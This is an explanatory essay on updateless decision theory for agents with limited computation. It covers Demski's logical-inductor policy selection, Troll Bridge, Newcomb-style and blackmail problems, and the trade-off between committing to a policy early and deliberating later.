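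An agent that reasons causally has good reason to bind itself before the predictor examines it. If the predictor is almost always right, committing to take only the opaque box will get the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for the commitment. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the same commitment would lose the agent $1,000. Schwarz describes such a commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. On this view, the agent made a rational decision when it bound itself. When it later takes one box, it isn't making a choice, so its behaviour is neither rational nor irrational.

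This is a good defence of taking both boxes for an agent that arrives at them unprepared. It also leaves less disagreement than first appears. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse to pay blackmailers, even though it recommends paying once the virus is out. A designer who writes the agent's program before anyone examines it can therefore adopt the same policy under either theory.

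The disagreement matters in practice when the agent itself has to make the commitment and the predictor has already seen its program. In what Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, the researcher steals a copy of the agent's original program. The agent can then modify itself to refuse to pay before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. He bases that decision on what he learns from the stolen copy, including whether an agent with that program would make this modification.

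An agent that follows causal decision theory does not modify itself to refuse. It takes the researcher's decision as given, because nothing it does now can affect the stolen copy. If he is going to release the virus, committing to refuse would raise the agent's loss from $100 million to at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the modification. An agent that regards the copy's reasoning as its own would accept the modification. The researcher would foresee this from the stolen program and not release the virus.

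Policy selection alone does not solve this problem. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal decision theorist who selects policies would still pay, because she treats the copy as independent of her. The agent also needs to know what would follow for everyone who reasons about its program if that program gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of this.

Agent Simulates Predictor raises the same difficulty if the predictor examined the agent's program before the agent began to think. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent was by then too late to commit itself, and that only its designer could have secured the million.

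## Selecting a policy at an early stage of reasoning

In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, an agent does best if it chooses its policy before it finishes thinking. Wei Dai designed UDT2 to do this but never specified it precisely. Abram Demski gave a precise version in December 2017. To choose a policy early and then keep thinking, the agent needs beliefs it can consult at any stage of its reasoning, and a logical inductor provides them.

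### A market in mathematical statements

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the inductor's probability for the statement, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. P_n stands for all the prices after n steps.

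At each step, the market receives a longer list of proved theorems, such as all those with proofs of up to n characters. It also receives buy and sell orders from traders, which are programs that compute their orders from the prices. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first statement and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net payment of $2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list of theorems, the trader's four shares are worth $4 and it owes nothing on the three it sold. Even if Goldbach's conjecture is true and the trader owes $1 on that share, it gains 53 cents.

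A market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonable running time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues build one by combining the traders into a single large trader, which includes more of them at each step. They then look for prices at which this large trader has almost nothing to gain. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys a share at low prices and sells it at high prices must do neither at some price in between.

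Any pattern that a trader could profit from eventually shows up in the prices. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, for example, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents for large n, long before the market can compute the digit. The market can also learn to estimate the output of a long computation without running it. An agent can therefore have sensible beliefs about a predictor before it can simulate her.

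Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computation inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has only poor bounds on how soon its probabilities become good.

### Garrabrant's two-part agent

Before Demski, Scott Garrabrant had tried to build an updateless agent out of two parts. One part deduced logical facts. The other had no access to these facts and chose a policy that assigned an action to every list of facts the first part might produce. The agent then applied the policy to the actual list.

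Garrabrant used a *universal inductor* to choose the policy, which *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes as a logical inductor that receives no theorems. For each policy, the agent calculated its expected utility over the worlds where it chose that policy, then took the policy with the highest value. Because the inductor had received no deductions, it was supposed to treat a distant digit of pi like an untossed coin.

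The attempt failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, not about what computations will output. It gives more weight to sequences that a short program can produce. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, but one that prints a million digits of pi and then departs from it must be longer, because it also has to specify the departure. After enough digits, a powerful universal inductor can therefore predict the later ones with near certainty, even without the axioms of arithmetic, so the part of the agent that chose the policy could already predict the digit it was supposed to be uncertain about.

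*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this knowledge need not hurt the agent in a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose the predictor pays the agent if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid her if it had been 0. An agent that is sure the digit is 1 expects to lose almost nothing by adopting the policy of paying on 0. But whether it gets the money depends on how the predictor imagines the digit being 0. If she imagines the agent's calculations unchanged, the agent will still be sure of the 1 and keep its policy of paying. If she changes the calculations too, the agent will be sure of the 0 and refuse. Two agents with the same beliefs could get different results because they calculated the digit differently.

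### Choosing at step f(n) and acting at step n

Demski's agent is uncertain about the digit because it has not had time to compute it. The agent faces a series of decision problems, with more computation for each one. On problem n, it does the following:

1. It runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices at that step to choose a policy.
3. It runs the inductor on to step n.
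4. It gives the later prices, P_n, to the policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

One of Demski's examples is f(n) = log n. With logarithms to base 2 and n = 1,048,576, the agent chooses its policy after 20 steps, about 0.002% of the total, and takes over a million more before it acts.

The input to the policy is the agent's whole state of belief at step n, which can include anything it has observed. If Π_n is the set of policies it considers and m = f(n), the selection rule is

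best_n = argmax over p in Π_n of E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

policy_n = a random member of Π_n if the agent is exploring, and best_n otherwise

A(n) = policy_n(P_n)

Here E_m is the expected value according to the prices at step m, U(x) is the utility the agent gets in problem x, and A(n) is its action. For each policy, the agent estimates the utility it would get given that it follows that policy. Evidential decision theory judges actions in the same way. But Demski's agent makes the estimate before it knows what others have predicted, so its policy still counts as evidence about their predictions.

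The formula uses an unspecified problem x because n may be too large for the early market to have traded in statements about it. If f rounds the logarithm down, the agent chooses at step 20 for every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151, and it picks the policy that looks best for an unspecified problem in that range. Demski expects this to do little harm because the policy can take the actual n into account later.

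The policy can be very simple. When nobody is predicting the agent, the agent can adopt "take the action with the highest expected utility under P_n", which leaves nearly all the thinking to the later stage. In the prime-number problem, this means answering according to the probability the agent has reached by step n, so the early stage doesn't have to find a good method for testing whether a number is prime.

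The set Π_n must grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must grow slowly. Suppose every policy is really worth $10 and the early estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The highest of 10 estimates will be about $13 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about $16.50. An agent that considers too many policies at once will tend to choose one it has overestimated. If this kept happening, a trader could profit by betting against the policies with the highest estimates. A logical inductor eventually eliminates such profits, but the trader needs enough time to find those policies. Demski thinks some rate of growth is slow enough but did not work out which.

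### Five-and-ten and forced exploration

In the *five-and-ten problem*, the agent can take $5 or $10, and nobody is predicting its choice. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the agent can still take the $5 if it judges each action by what it expects given that it takes that action. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the market price, so it takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so it is void, and the trader can make the same bet in the next round.

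An agent that sometimes *explores*, by acting at random, avoids this trap. Whenever exploration leads it to take the $10, the trader loses its bet. After enough losses, the trader can no longer hold the price down and the agent learns to take the $10. The agent must never stop exploring entirely. *density zero exploration* considers an agent that explores with probability 2^(−n) on problem n. This agent would expect to explore only once over an infinite series of problems, so a rich enough trader could outlast it. With a probability of 1/n, the expected number of explorations is infinite, although it is only about 14 in the first million problems.

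Ordinary exploration can mislead an agent whose actions others predict, because it shows only what happens when the agent does something they didn't expect. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and a predictor adds $1,000 if she expects it to take the $5. If the agent takes the $5 only in random experiments that she can't foresee, it never gets the bonus for doing so. It therefore concludes that the $10 is better and misses the $1,000 every time.

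Demski therefore makes the exploration unpredictable at step f(n) but predictable later. The random choices come from statements about the market's own early prices, such as "the price of this statement at step m is below 50 cents". The market can't get such a statement right at step m, but anyone who runs it for longer can look up the price. A predictor who does so knows when the agent will take the $5, and adds the $1,000. The agent then learns that a policy of taking the $5 pays better.

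*Predictable Exploration*, an October 2017 forerunner of the method, uses the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate why the agent explores whole policies instead of single actions. If an opponent can foresee that the agent will cooperate whatever happens, she can safely defect. The agent could instead try a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the opponent. Against this policy, she does better by being more likely to cooperate. Demski considers it plausible that two agents using policy selection would both end up near NicerBot, but he has no proof. That outcome isn't stable, since each agent would gain by cooperating slightly less than the other.

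### A coin made of digits

Counterfactual mugging can also use a *logical coin*, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd she gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. The amounts come from *Counterfactual Mugging*, which describes the original version with an ordinary coin.

At step f(n), the agent gives each case a probability of one half. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. By step n, the agent may know that the digit is even and that paying will only lose it $100, but it still pays because its policy is to pay when asked.

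Paying looks better to the agent as long as its early beliefs leave it less than about 99% sure that the digit is even. But if f(n) steps are enough to compute the digit, the agent will refuse whenever the digit is even. A slower-growing f prevents this for more digits, but the agent then has less reliable beliefs when it chooses a policy. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent willing to pay on coins that are easy to compute must also take seriously many other possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

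### A predictor who runs the same market

Demski models Agent Simulates Predictor using three stages of one market. The agent chooses its policy at step f(n), the predictor stops at a later step g(n), and the agent acts later still, at step n. If n is about a million, for example, f(n) could be 20 and g(n) could be 1,000. The predictor can then recompute the agent's choice of policy and work out its consequences, and the agent can later compute the prediction exactly.

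If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent can choose a policy of taking both boxes just under 5% of the time and earn up to $50 more on average than by always taking one. If she instead puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of her confidence, the agent should always take only the opaque box, because each percentage point added to its chance of taking both would lose it $10,000 and gain it $10.

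The method fails if f(n) is larger than g(n), for example 5,000 instead of 20. The agent can then know the prediction before it chooses its policy, so it takes both boxes. Even when f(n) is small enough, the predictor needs experience with such problems to become accurate, so the result holds only in the long run.

*Predictable Exploration* includes a comment on why an early market does better here than a short search for proofs. Suppose the predictor uses a stronger system of logic than the agent. To stop thinking at the right moment, an agent that relies on proofs would have to prove both that its choice was still simple enough for the predictor to foresee and that her predictions were sound. It probably can't prove both at the same stage. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust the stronger system without proving it sound.

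In another of Demski's examples, an agent's creator wants it to plant flowers. Planting takes effort, but the agent would prefer planting to never existing. The creator examines the agent's program and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. At step f(n), the agent should choose to plant, since otherwise it would never exist. But if its axioms describe its own situation, it may already be able to deduce at that step that it exists. It then has no reason to plant, however small f(n) is.

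### A letter about a disaster

In *XOR blackmail*, a reliable predictor knows whether a disaster will strike the agent. She sends a letter asking for money if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay in response to the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and would cost the agent $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000.

| Policy | Disaster (1%) | No disaster (99%) | Average loss |
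|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay | A letter arrives and the agent loses $1,000,000 | No letter, no loss | $10,000 |
| Pay | No letter, and the agent loses $1,000,000 | A letter arrives and the agent loses $1,000 | $10,990 |

An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter will pay, because paying is then evidence that there will be no disaster and refusing is evidence that there will be one, so paying $1,000 seems worthwhile. At step f(n), however, no letter has arrived, and the probability of the disaster is 1% under either policy. A policy of paying only adds an average loss of $990, so the agent chooses to refuse.

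In Demski's formal setup, the predictor needs to find out how the agent would respond to a letter that she may never send. The predictor shows the letter to a simulated copy of the agent in every case, and sends it to the real agent only if the rule calls for it.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's method does not solve *Troll Bridge*. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. An agent that crosses because it judges crossing to be best is safe. Not crossing is worth 5, crossing safely is worth 10, and crossing as the bridge explodes is worth 0.

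The trouble comes from *Löb's theorem*. Suppose a formal system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some particular statement. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". For large enough n, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the market has seen it by step f(n).
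2. According to the early prices, crossing is then worth about 0 and staying is worth 5, so the agent's chosen policy is to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true.

The agent's own logic can carry out these four steps, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X without any assumption. Once the proof is available to the early market, the agent crosses the bridge only when it explores, and the explosion then confirms its belief. Each time it stays off the bridge, it gets 5 when it could have had 10.

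A slower-growing f only postpones this failure. If the market needs 1,000 steps to incorporate the proof, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n that started out crossing could keep crossing safely until n reached about 10^301. But as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually runs long enough to incorporate the proof. Demski's successes with the other problems are also long-run results, so he can't dismiss this failure for being remote.

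Demski had not checked the argument in detail when he published it. Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money at once if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears. He conceded that the argument might fail if prices move towards $1 quickly but not immediately.

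*Troll Bridge* later set out several versions of the argument and attributed them all to Sam Eisenstat. In one, an agent that weighs probabilities refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would gain it 10. It refuses because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, not because it is cautious. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. *Troll Bridge* states this last result without proving it.

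One commenter found the agent's reasoning sane, since crossing would show that something had gone wrong with the agent. The reply was a comparison with chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out where it leads, not assume that only a madman would play it and that his own later moves would therefore be terrible. Otherwise he may avoid a good move only because he expects to avoid it. I think the comparison is fair, because nothing about the bridge itself makes crossing dangerous.

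*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions two ways for the agent to get across. One is to let its beliefs follow logic more loosely. If a proof of X doesn't make the agent believe X, step 2 and the rest of the argument fail. The other is to judge actions by what they would bring about rather than what they are evidence for. Demski's selection rule does neither, because it relies on an inductor that learns to respect proofs and it treats the choice of a policy as evidence.

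### Poor early beliefs and a fixed policy

Even where the method works, its most serious limit is the quality of the beliefs at step f(n). Demski proves nothing about any particular n, and choosing at an early step makes the agent slower to reach good policies. In his 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he adds that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about beliefs after a short time, which is when the agent has to choose. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent would need about 10^30 steps in total before the early stage had 100 steps. Until then, its policy may depend mostly on which traders happened to enter the market first.

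The agent also can't reconsider its policy after step f(n). It can choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding, much as UDT2 can put off its choice, but only if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize that they are unreliable. A clever policy might also examine other policies at step n and copy the best one. Demski notes that nothing ensures the agent will choose such a policy, and he would have preferred a method that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to this problem and sketched conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their properties over time.

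Demski himself calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". It works only if f(n) comes after the agent's beliefs have become sensible and before the agent learns whatever it should not act on. Demski offers no principle for finding that point.

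## What is lost by searching without the input

An agent that settles its policy early, as Demski's does, compares policies before it knows which input it will face. With unlimited computation, it loses nothing by doing so. Let f(x, y) again be the payoff of action y on input x, and let g be a table that lists one action for every input. Then

E[max over y of f(x, y)] = max over g of E[f(x, g(x))]

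The left side is the average payoff of an agent that waits for its input and then takes the best action. The right side is the average payoff of an agent that picks the best table beforehand and looks up its action. No table can do better than the first agent, because its entry for each input is at most as good as the best action for that input. The table that lists the best action for every input does exactly as well, whereas the single fixed action in Good's inequality can do worse.

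*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on adapting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computation, adds the condition that the probabilities of the inputs must not depend on g. If a predictor responds to the table, choosing a table can be worth more than waiting for the input. The equality also ignores the steps needed to fill in the table, which matter a great deal to an agent with a budget.

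### A million entries for one decision

Suppose the input is 20 bits long. A full table then needs an entry for each of the 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs, and an agent that faces a single decision uses only one of them. If each entry takes 1,000 steps to work out, filling the table takes about a billion steps, while an agent that waits for its input needs only 1,000.

With a budget of a million steps, the agent could fill in 1,000 entries before its input arrived. If all inputs are equally likely, it has about a 0.1% chance of having prepared the right one. Each further bit of input doubles the size of the table and halves this chance, even if working out the answer for each input takes no longer.

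More decisions make the table more useful, but they don't justify filling it in beforehand. The agent could instead work out each answer when its input first comes up and store it for reuse. After 1,048,576 random inputs, it would have filled in about 63% of the table. Apart from storing and looking up answers, this agent never does more work than one that prepares the whole table, because it works out only the entries it needs, each once.

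Preparing entries before the input arrives makes sense if steps taken then are less valuable than later ones, perhaps because the machine would otherwise be idle. Suppose one step after the input arrives is worth t steps before it. Preparing an entry is then worthwhile if the agent has more than a 1 in t chance of needing it. With t = 10, the agent should prepare answers to inputs that have more than a 10% chance of coming up. A chess player can expect to meet the common openings many times, so it makes sense to prepare them. If the input is a single random 20-bit string, each entry has only about a one in a million chance of being needed, so t would have to be about a million.

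### A method instead of a table

A policy can also be a short program, like trial division, that does its thinking after the input arrives.

In the puzzle Lights Out, for example, the player faces a grid of switches, each on or off, and has to reach a target pattern. Pressing a switch flips the switches next to it. On a 4 × 5 grid, the input is a list of 20 bits that shows which switches differ from the target, so a table of solutions would again have about a million entries. At 20 bits per solution, the table would take up about 21 million bits.

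Pressing a switch twice has no effect, and the order of the presses doesn't matter. A solution is therefore a set of switches to press, and finding it means solving 20 equations modulo two. On a 4 × 5 grid, the equations have exactly one solution for every input. An agent can solve them once in general form, which tells it which input bits to add up for each switch. It then presses the switch if the sum is odd. All 20 rules fit into 400 bits.

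Working out the rules takes roughly 15,000 elementary steps and doesn't use the input. Applying the finished rules to an input takes at most about 400 steps, while solving the equations for it takes roughly 3,000. An agent that prepares the rules for a single puzzle therefore does about five times as much work as one that waits for the puzzle and solves its equations, but from the sixth puzzle on it has done less work in total. The loss is much smaller than the loss from filling in a table.

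The agent in this example already knows how to solve equations. An agent that doesn't must first discover a method, and most of the loss comes from that discovery. If it searches through all possible programs and proofs, the additive constant in Hutter's theorem shows how long the search can take.

Some problems also have no fast solution, so no amount of policy search can remove the need for a long calculation once the input is known. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a classic result of complexity theory, that some yes-or-no questions take a long time to answer on any machine, and turn such a question into a decision problem. For example, some policy solves one such problem perfectly in about n³ steps on inputs of n bits, while every policy limited to n² steps does worse by an arbitrarily large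 margin. The theorem covers programs up to a fixed maximum length.

In a second theorem, Ghugare and colleagues show that a quick policy can match the best policy on every training task and still do far worse on infinitely many longer tasks. An agent that searches without its actual input can therefore find a rule that passes all its tests but fails on that input. Waiting for the input at least lets the agent direct its computation at the task it has.

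### When a search pays for itself

Suppose finding a general method takes 1,000,000 steps and using it takes 10 steps per decision. Solving an input without the method takes 1,000 steps.

| Number of decisions | Steps if the agent solves each input afresh | Steps if it searches first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,010 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1,010 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

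The method saves 990 steps per decision, so it makes up for the 1,000,000 steps of search after about 1,010 decisions. For a single decision, searching first takes about a thousand times as many steps as not searching.

The number of decisions needed to make up for the search depends far more on the length of the search than on the speed of the method. Even if the method took no steps, the agent would need 1,000 decisions to save as many steps as the search used. If the search took half as long, about 505 decisions would be enough. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding the method, the agent would need about 2,020 decisions for the average saving to equal the steps used in the search.

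With a fixed budget of 500,000 steps, the agent can't finish the search, but it can solve 500 inputs afresh. With 2,000,000 steps, it can solve 2,000 inputs afresh, or search first and then handle 100,000. The best share of the budget to spend on search is therefore zero for the smaller budget and, if there are enough decisions to make, one half for the larger. With 11,000,000 steps, the agent could search and then handle a million decisions, and the search would take about 9% of the budget.

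An agent often doesn't know how many decisions it will face, but it can limit its loss by solving the first 1,010 inputs afresh and then starting the search. If there are fewer decisions than that, this is the best choice. In the worst case, the decisions stop just after the search, and the agent has used about 2,010,000 steps, compared with about 1,010,000 if it had searched at the start. The agent therefore never uses more than twice as many steps as it would have if it had known the number of decisions in advance. This rule requires the agent to know roughly how long the search will take, which is often as hard to judge as the number of decisions.

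### Keeping what earlier work produced

An agent can also prepare for later inputs without a separate search, by keeping results it had to work out anyway. In Sunehag's example, a string of bits grows by one bit at a time, and after each new bit the agent must say whether the string contains an odd or even number of ones. Starting afresh each time takes n + 1 steps for a string of n bits, but an agent that has kept its last answer and its place in the string needs only two. Over 100 such tasks, keeping this information reduces the total from 5,150 steps to 200.

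This kind of preparation avoids most of the loss from searching without the input, because every stored result comes from an input the agent faced. It helps only if later tasks resemble earlier ones. Sunehag also mentions Hashlife, a program for the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how patterns of cells on a grid change over time. Hashlife stores blocks of cells along with what they turn into, and reuses the result when the same block reappears.

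Storing something can also take work. Sunehag's condition for keeping a component over H future tasks is

H × (saving per task − upkeep per task) > initial cost

In the example with 1,000,000 steps of search, upkeep of 90 steps per decision would raise the break-even point from about 1,010 decisions to about 1,111. With upkeep of 990 steps or more, the method would never break even.

The condition assumes that the component is equally useful on every task. Sunehag also considers a component that helps only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose each use saves 990 steps and upkeep takes one step per task. By task 1,024, the component has saved 10,890 steps and required only 1,024 steps of upkeep. But the next use is another 1,024 tasks away, so keeping the component until then would take 1,024 steps to save 990. The agent should discard it, even though it has been worthwhile so far.

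The agent can use a similar comparison to decide how much work to put into protecting a stored method. According to Sunehag, protection is worthwhile if it takes fewer steps per task than the chance of a loss multiplied by the steps needed to recover. If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its method on each task and would have to repeat a search of 1,000,000 steps, protection is worth up to 100 steps per task. If it has a backup that takes 1,000 steps to restore, protection is worth only a tenth of a step per task.

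### Measurements of preparation against deliberation

Preparation can guide later search instead of replacing it. Pinto and Fern (2017), in *Learning Partial Policies to Speedup MDP Tree Search*, tested this on Galcon, a strategy game, and Yahtzee, a dice game. From about 200 slowly played games of each, a program learned which moves to ignore. Ignoring 90% of moves at three successive turns makes the tree of possibilities 1,000 times smaller. With little time per move, search that ignored these moves did much better than ordinary search. With more time, it kept its lead at Galcon but only matched ordinary search at Yahtzee. However, a general rule for ignoring moves sometimes excludes the best move in the current position. Preparation can also be slow, since playing the Galcon training games at 600 seconds per move could take up to 3,000 hours.

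*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search extra training can replace, using about 200 networks trained to play Hex. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At this rate, the extra training reduces total computation only if play would otherwise use almost ten times as much as the original training. Jones notes that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

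In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave language models mathematical problems with the final question removed. The models wrote down inferences that might help before receiving the question. They then needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy, not counting the preparation. When preparation was counted and computation after the question was weighted ten times as heavily, preparing reduced the total per question by a factor of up to 2.5 with ten questions per problem, but was less favourable with fewer questions. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict. When models could use a lot of computation after receiving the question, those without preparation sometimes did slightly better.

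Ghugare and colleagues tested on 31 tasks how much a policy loses without extra computation before each move, using a small network that can repeat the same block of computation. With ten repetitions, it solved 72% of its training tasks on the 4 × 5 Lights Out grid. A network of similar size without repetition solved 2%, and a third network, with about five times as many parameters and twice the computation but no repeated block, solved 0.3%. The amount of computation therefore can't explain the result by itself, and the policy also needed a form that suited a step-by-step method.

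### When one situation affects another

In all these cases, the agent could work on one input without considering what it would do on the others. If somebody responds to its whole policy, the agent has to consider all the inputs together, and the search becomes far larger. Diffractor estimates how much larger for an agent that receives one of *o* possible observations at each of *n* time steps and then takes one of *a* possible actions.

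The agent's input at any point is the string of observations so far, and there are about o^n such strings. With two possible observations and 20 steps, this is again about a million. A policy gives an action for every string, so UDT1.1 would have to evaluate about a^(o^n) policies. With two actions, this number has more than 315,000 digits.

A better search method cannot avoid this without further assumptions. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy in every situation. An agent in that environment could try every other policy and learn nothing about the one that is rewarded. Even describing the environment takes an enormous amount of information, because the probability of each observation may be different for every policy.

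Diffractor's first simplification assumes that influences add up, so changing the action in one situation changes the probability of an observation in another by the same amount, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent then needs to know only how each action in each situation affects each observation in every other situation, instead of needing a separate description for each policy.

The second simplification leaves out how these effects come about. The agent keeps an estimate of how each action in each situation affects its overall expected utility. It might judge, for instance, that a habit of keeping secrets usually benefits it, without working out which people respond to the habit or when. This greatly reduces the computation needed, as the following estimates show.

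| What the agent assumes or tracks | Numbers needed | With two actions, two observations and 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anything may depend on the whole policy | o · o^n · a^(o^n) | A number with more than 315,000 digits |
| Influences between situations add up | a · o^(2n+1) | 4.4 trillion |
| Only effects on overall expected utility | a · o^n | 2.1 million |

The last figure is only about twice the number of rows in an ordinary table, so the simplifications remove nearly all the difficulty that a predictor adds. The problem is still larger than a single decision, and the numbers double with every further step. Diffractor suggests that an agent could do much better by grouping similar situations, but has no principled way to form the groups.

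The simplifications can also lead the agent to a worse policy. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game, in which an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The expected payoff is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

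The payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. Both probabilities are linear in p, as the first simplification requires, but the payoff depends on their product, so it follows a curve. The value of fighting slightly more often therefore depends on how often the agent already fights.

Diffractor's agent deals with this by starting from its present policy and asking which small change would help. In the Surprise Game, it finds that it gains by fighting more often when p is below 1/4 and loses by doing so when p is above 1/4, so it ends up near the best policy. In a larger problem, the same procedure may stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even when a very different one would be better. Diffractor expects this to be rare when there are many ways to change a policy, based on experience with similar methods, but has no proof.

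To compare policies, even an agent that could search every table has to calculate quantities such as the chance of rain or the effect of refusing a blackmailer. The results influence its choice much as observations do, but the table has no entries for them. The agent could add an entry for every possible result, but filling in the larger table would take further calculations, and the table would have no entries for their results either.

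Diffractor concludes that no agent can plan a good response to everything in advance. UDT1.1 seems to avoid this limit only because the problem description already contains everything the agent needs to know about its environment. An agent without such a description must do some learning before it can choose a sensible policy.

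## How early to fix the policy

The longer an agent learns before it chooses a policy, the better its beliefs will be. But by the time it chooses, the people who predict it may have already made their predictions. If it chooses early, it can still influence those predictions, but it may choose badly.

In *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, a question posted on a decision theory forum in 2017, the poster complained that updateless decision theory ignores how long an agent should think before it acts. Working out a complete plan would take infinite computation, so a real agent has to start acting without one. The poster wondered whether such an agent should gradually come to behave as the theory recommends or simply update on what it sees.

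Demski answered that the conflict is smaller than it looks. An agent should think for as long as it can, but decide how to use its conclusions as early as it sensibly can. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, it can decide early on that if it ever finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it will take only one. This makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. If the agent waits until it has found the proof, the same decision looks pointless, because the prediction now seems fixed. Demski had not yet worked this out in detail.

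Demski gave the prisoner's dilemma as a second example. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent can decide early to predict the other player's move and then copy it. If the other player foresees this, she gets $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting, so she cooperates. The agent has to think for long enough to discover this plan, but it must adopt the plan before it knows her move. Once it knows that she will cooperate, defecting looks $2 better. Demski said it was far from clear how to balance thinking longer against committing early.

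An invented example shows how the best moment depends on the predictor. An agent faces Newcomb's problem and settles its policy after m steps. The chance that its beliefs are good enough by then to recommend taking only the opaque box is 1 − e^(−m/20). The chance that the predictor can follow reasoning of that length is e^(−m/R), where R measures her reach. If the two are independent, the agent gets the million with probability

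(1 − e^(−m/20)) × e^(−m/R)

| Predictor's reach R | Best step for settling the policy | Chance of the million | Chance if the agent settles at step 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 25% | 14% |
| 100 | 36 | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 79 | 91% | 81% |

An agent that doesn't know the predictor's reach can learn it only by thinking about her. That also takes computation steps, and the agent may discover her prediction before it has fixed a policy.

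### Bound by an early mistake

Cole Wyeth thinks choosing a policy too early is much more dangerous than choosing it too late. The usual argument for updatelessness is that it makes an agent consistent, since an agent that keeps every commitment its earlier self would have made never works against that self. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth accepts consistency as a good standard for beliefs but argues that updateless decision theory takes it too far. A prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. Ordinary agents with reasonable priors can expect to correct their mistakes and eventually agree. An updateless agent learns the same facts but keeps judging its policies by its original beliefs.

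It is also unclear how old those beliefs should be. Wyeth spent a week talking to people who work on the theory and found no agreement. On the strongest view, the agent should use beliefs that predate its creation, because its creator may have studied its program before deciding whether to run it. But with those beliefs, it would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. If the agent instead uses its beliefs at creation, it could in principle make all its commitments then. According to Wyeth, it doesn't because a bounded agent cannot think through every possible commitment at that point, so it has to work out later what it should have committed to.

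Dai's theory applies the same treatment to mathematical beliefs. Wyeth objects that an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose an agent can earn $100 a day for 1,000 days by using its later calculations. Early on, it assigns a 2% probability to a mathematical claim. If the claim is true, a predictor will pay $10 million to any agent that ignores its later calculations. The agent therefore expects $200,000 from ignoring them and $100,000 from using them. It later proves the claim false, but if it is updateless about mathematics, it still ignores its calculations and gives up the $100,000.

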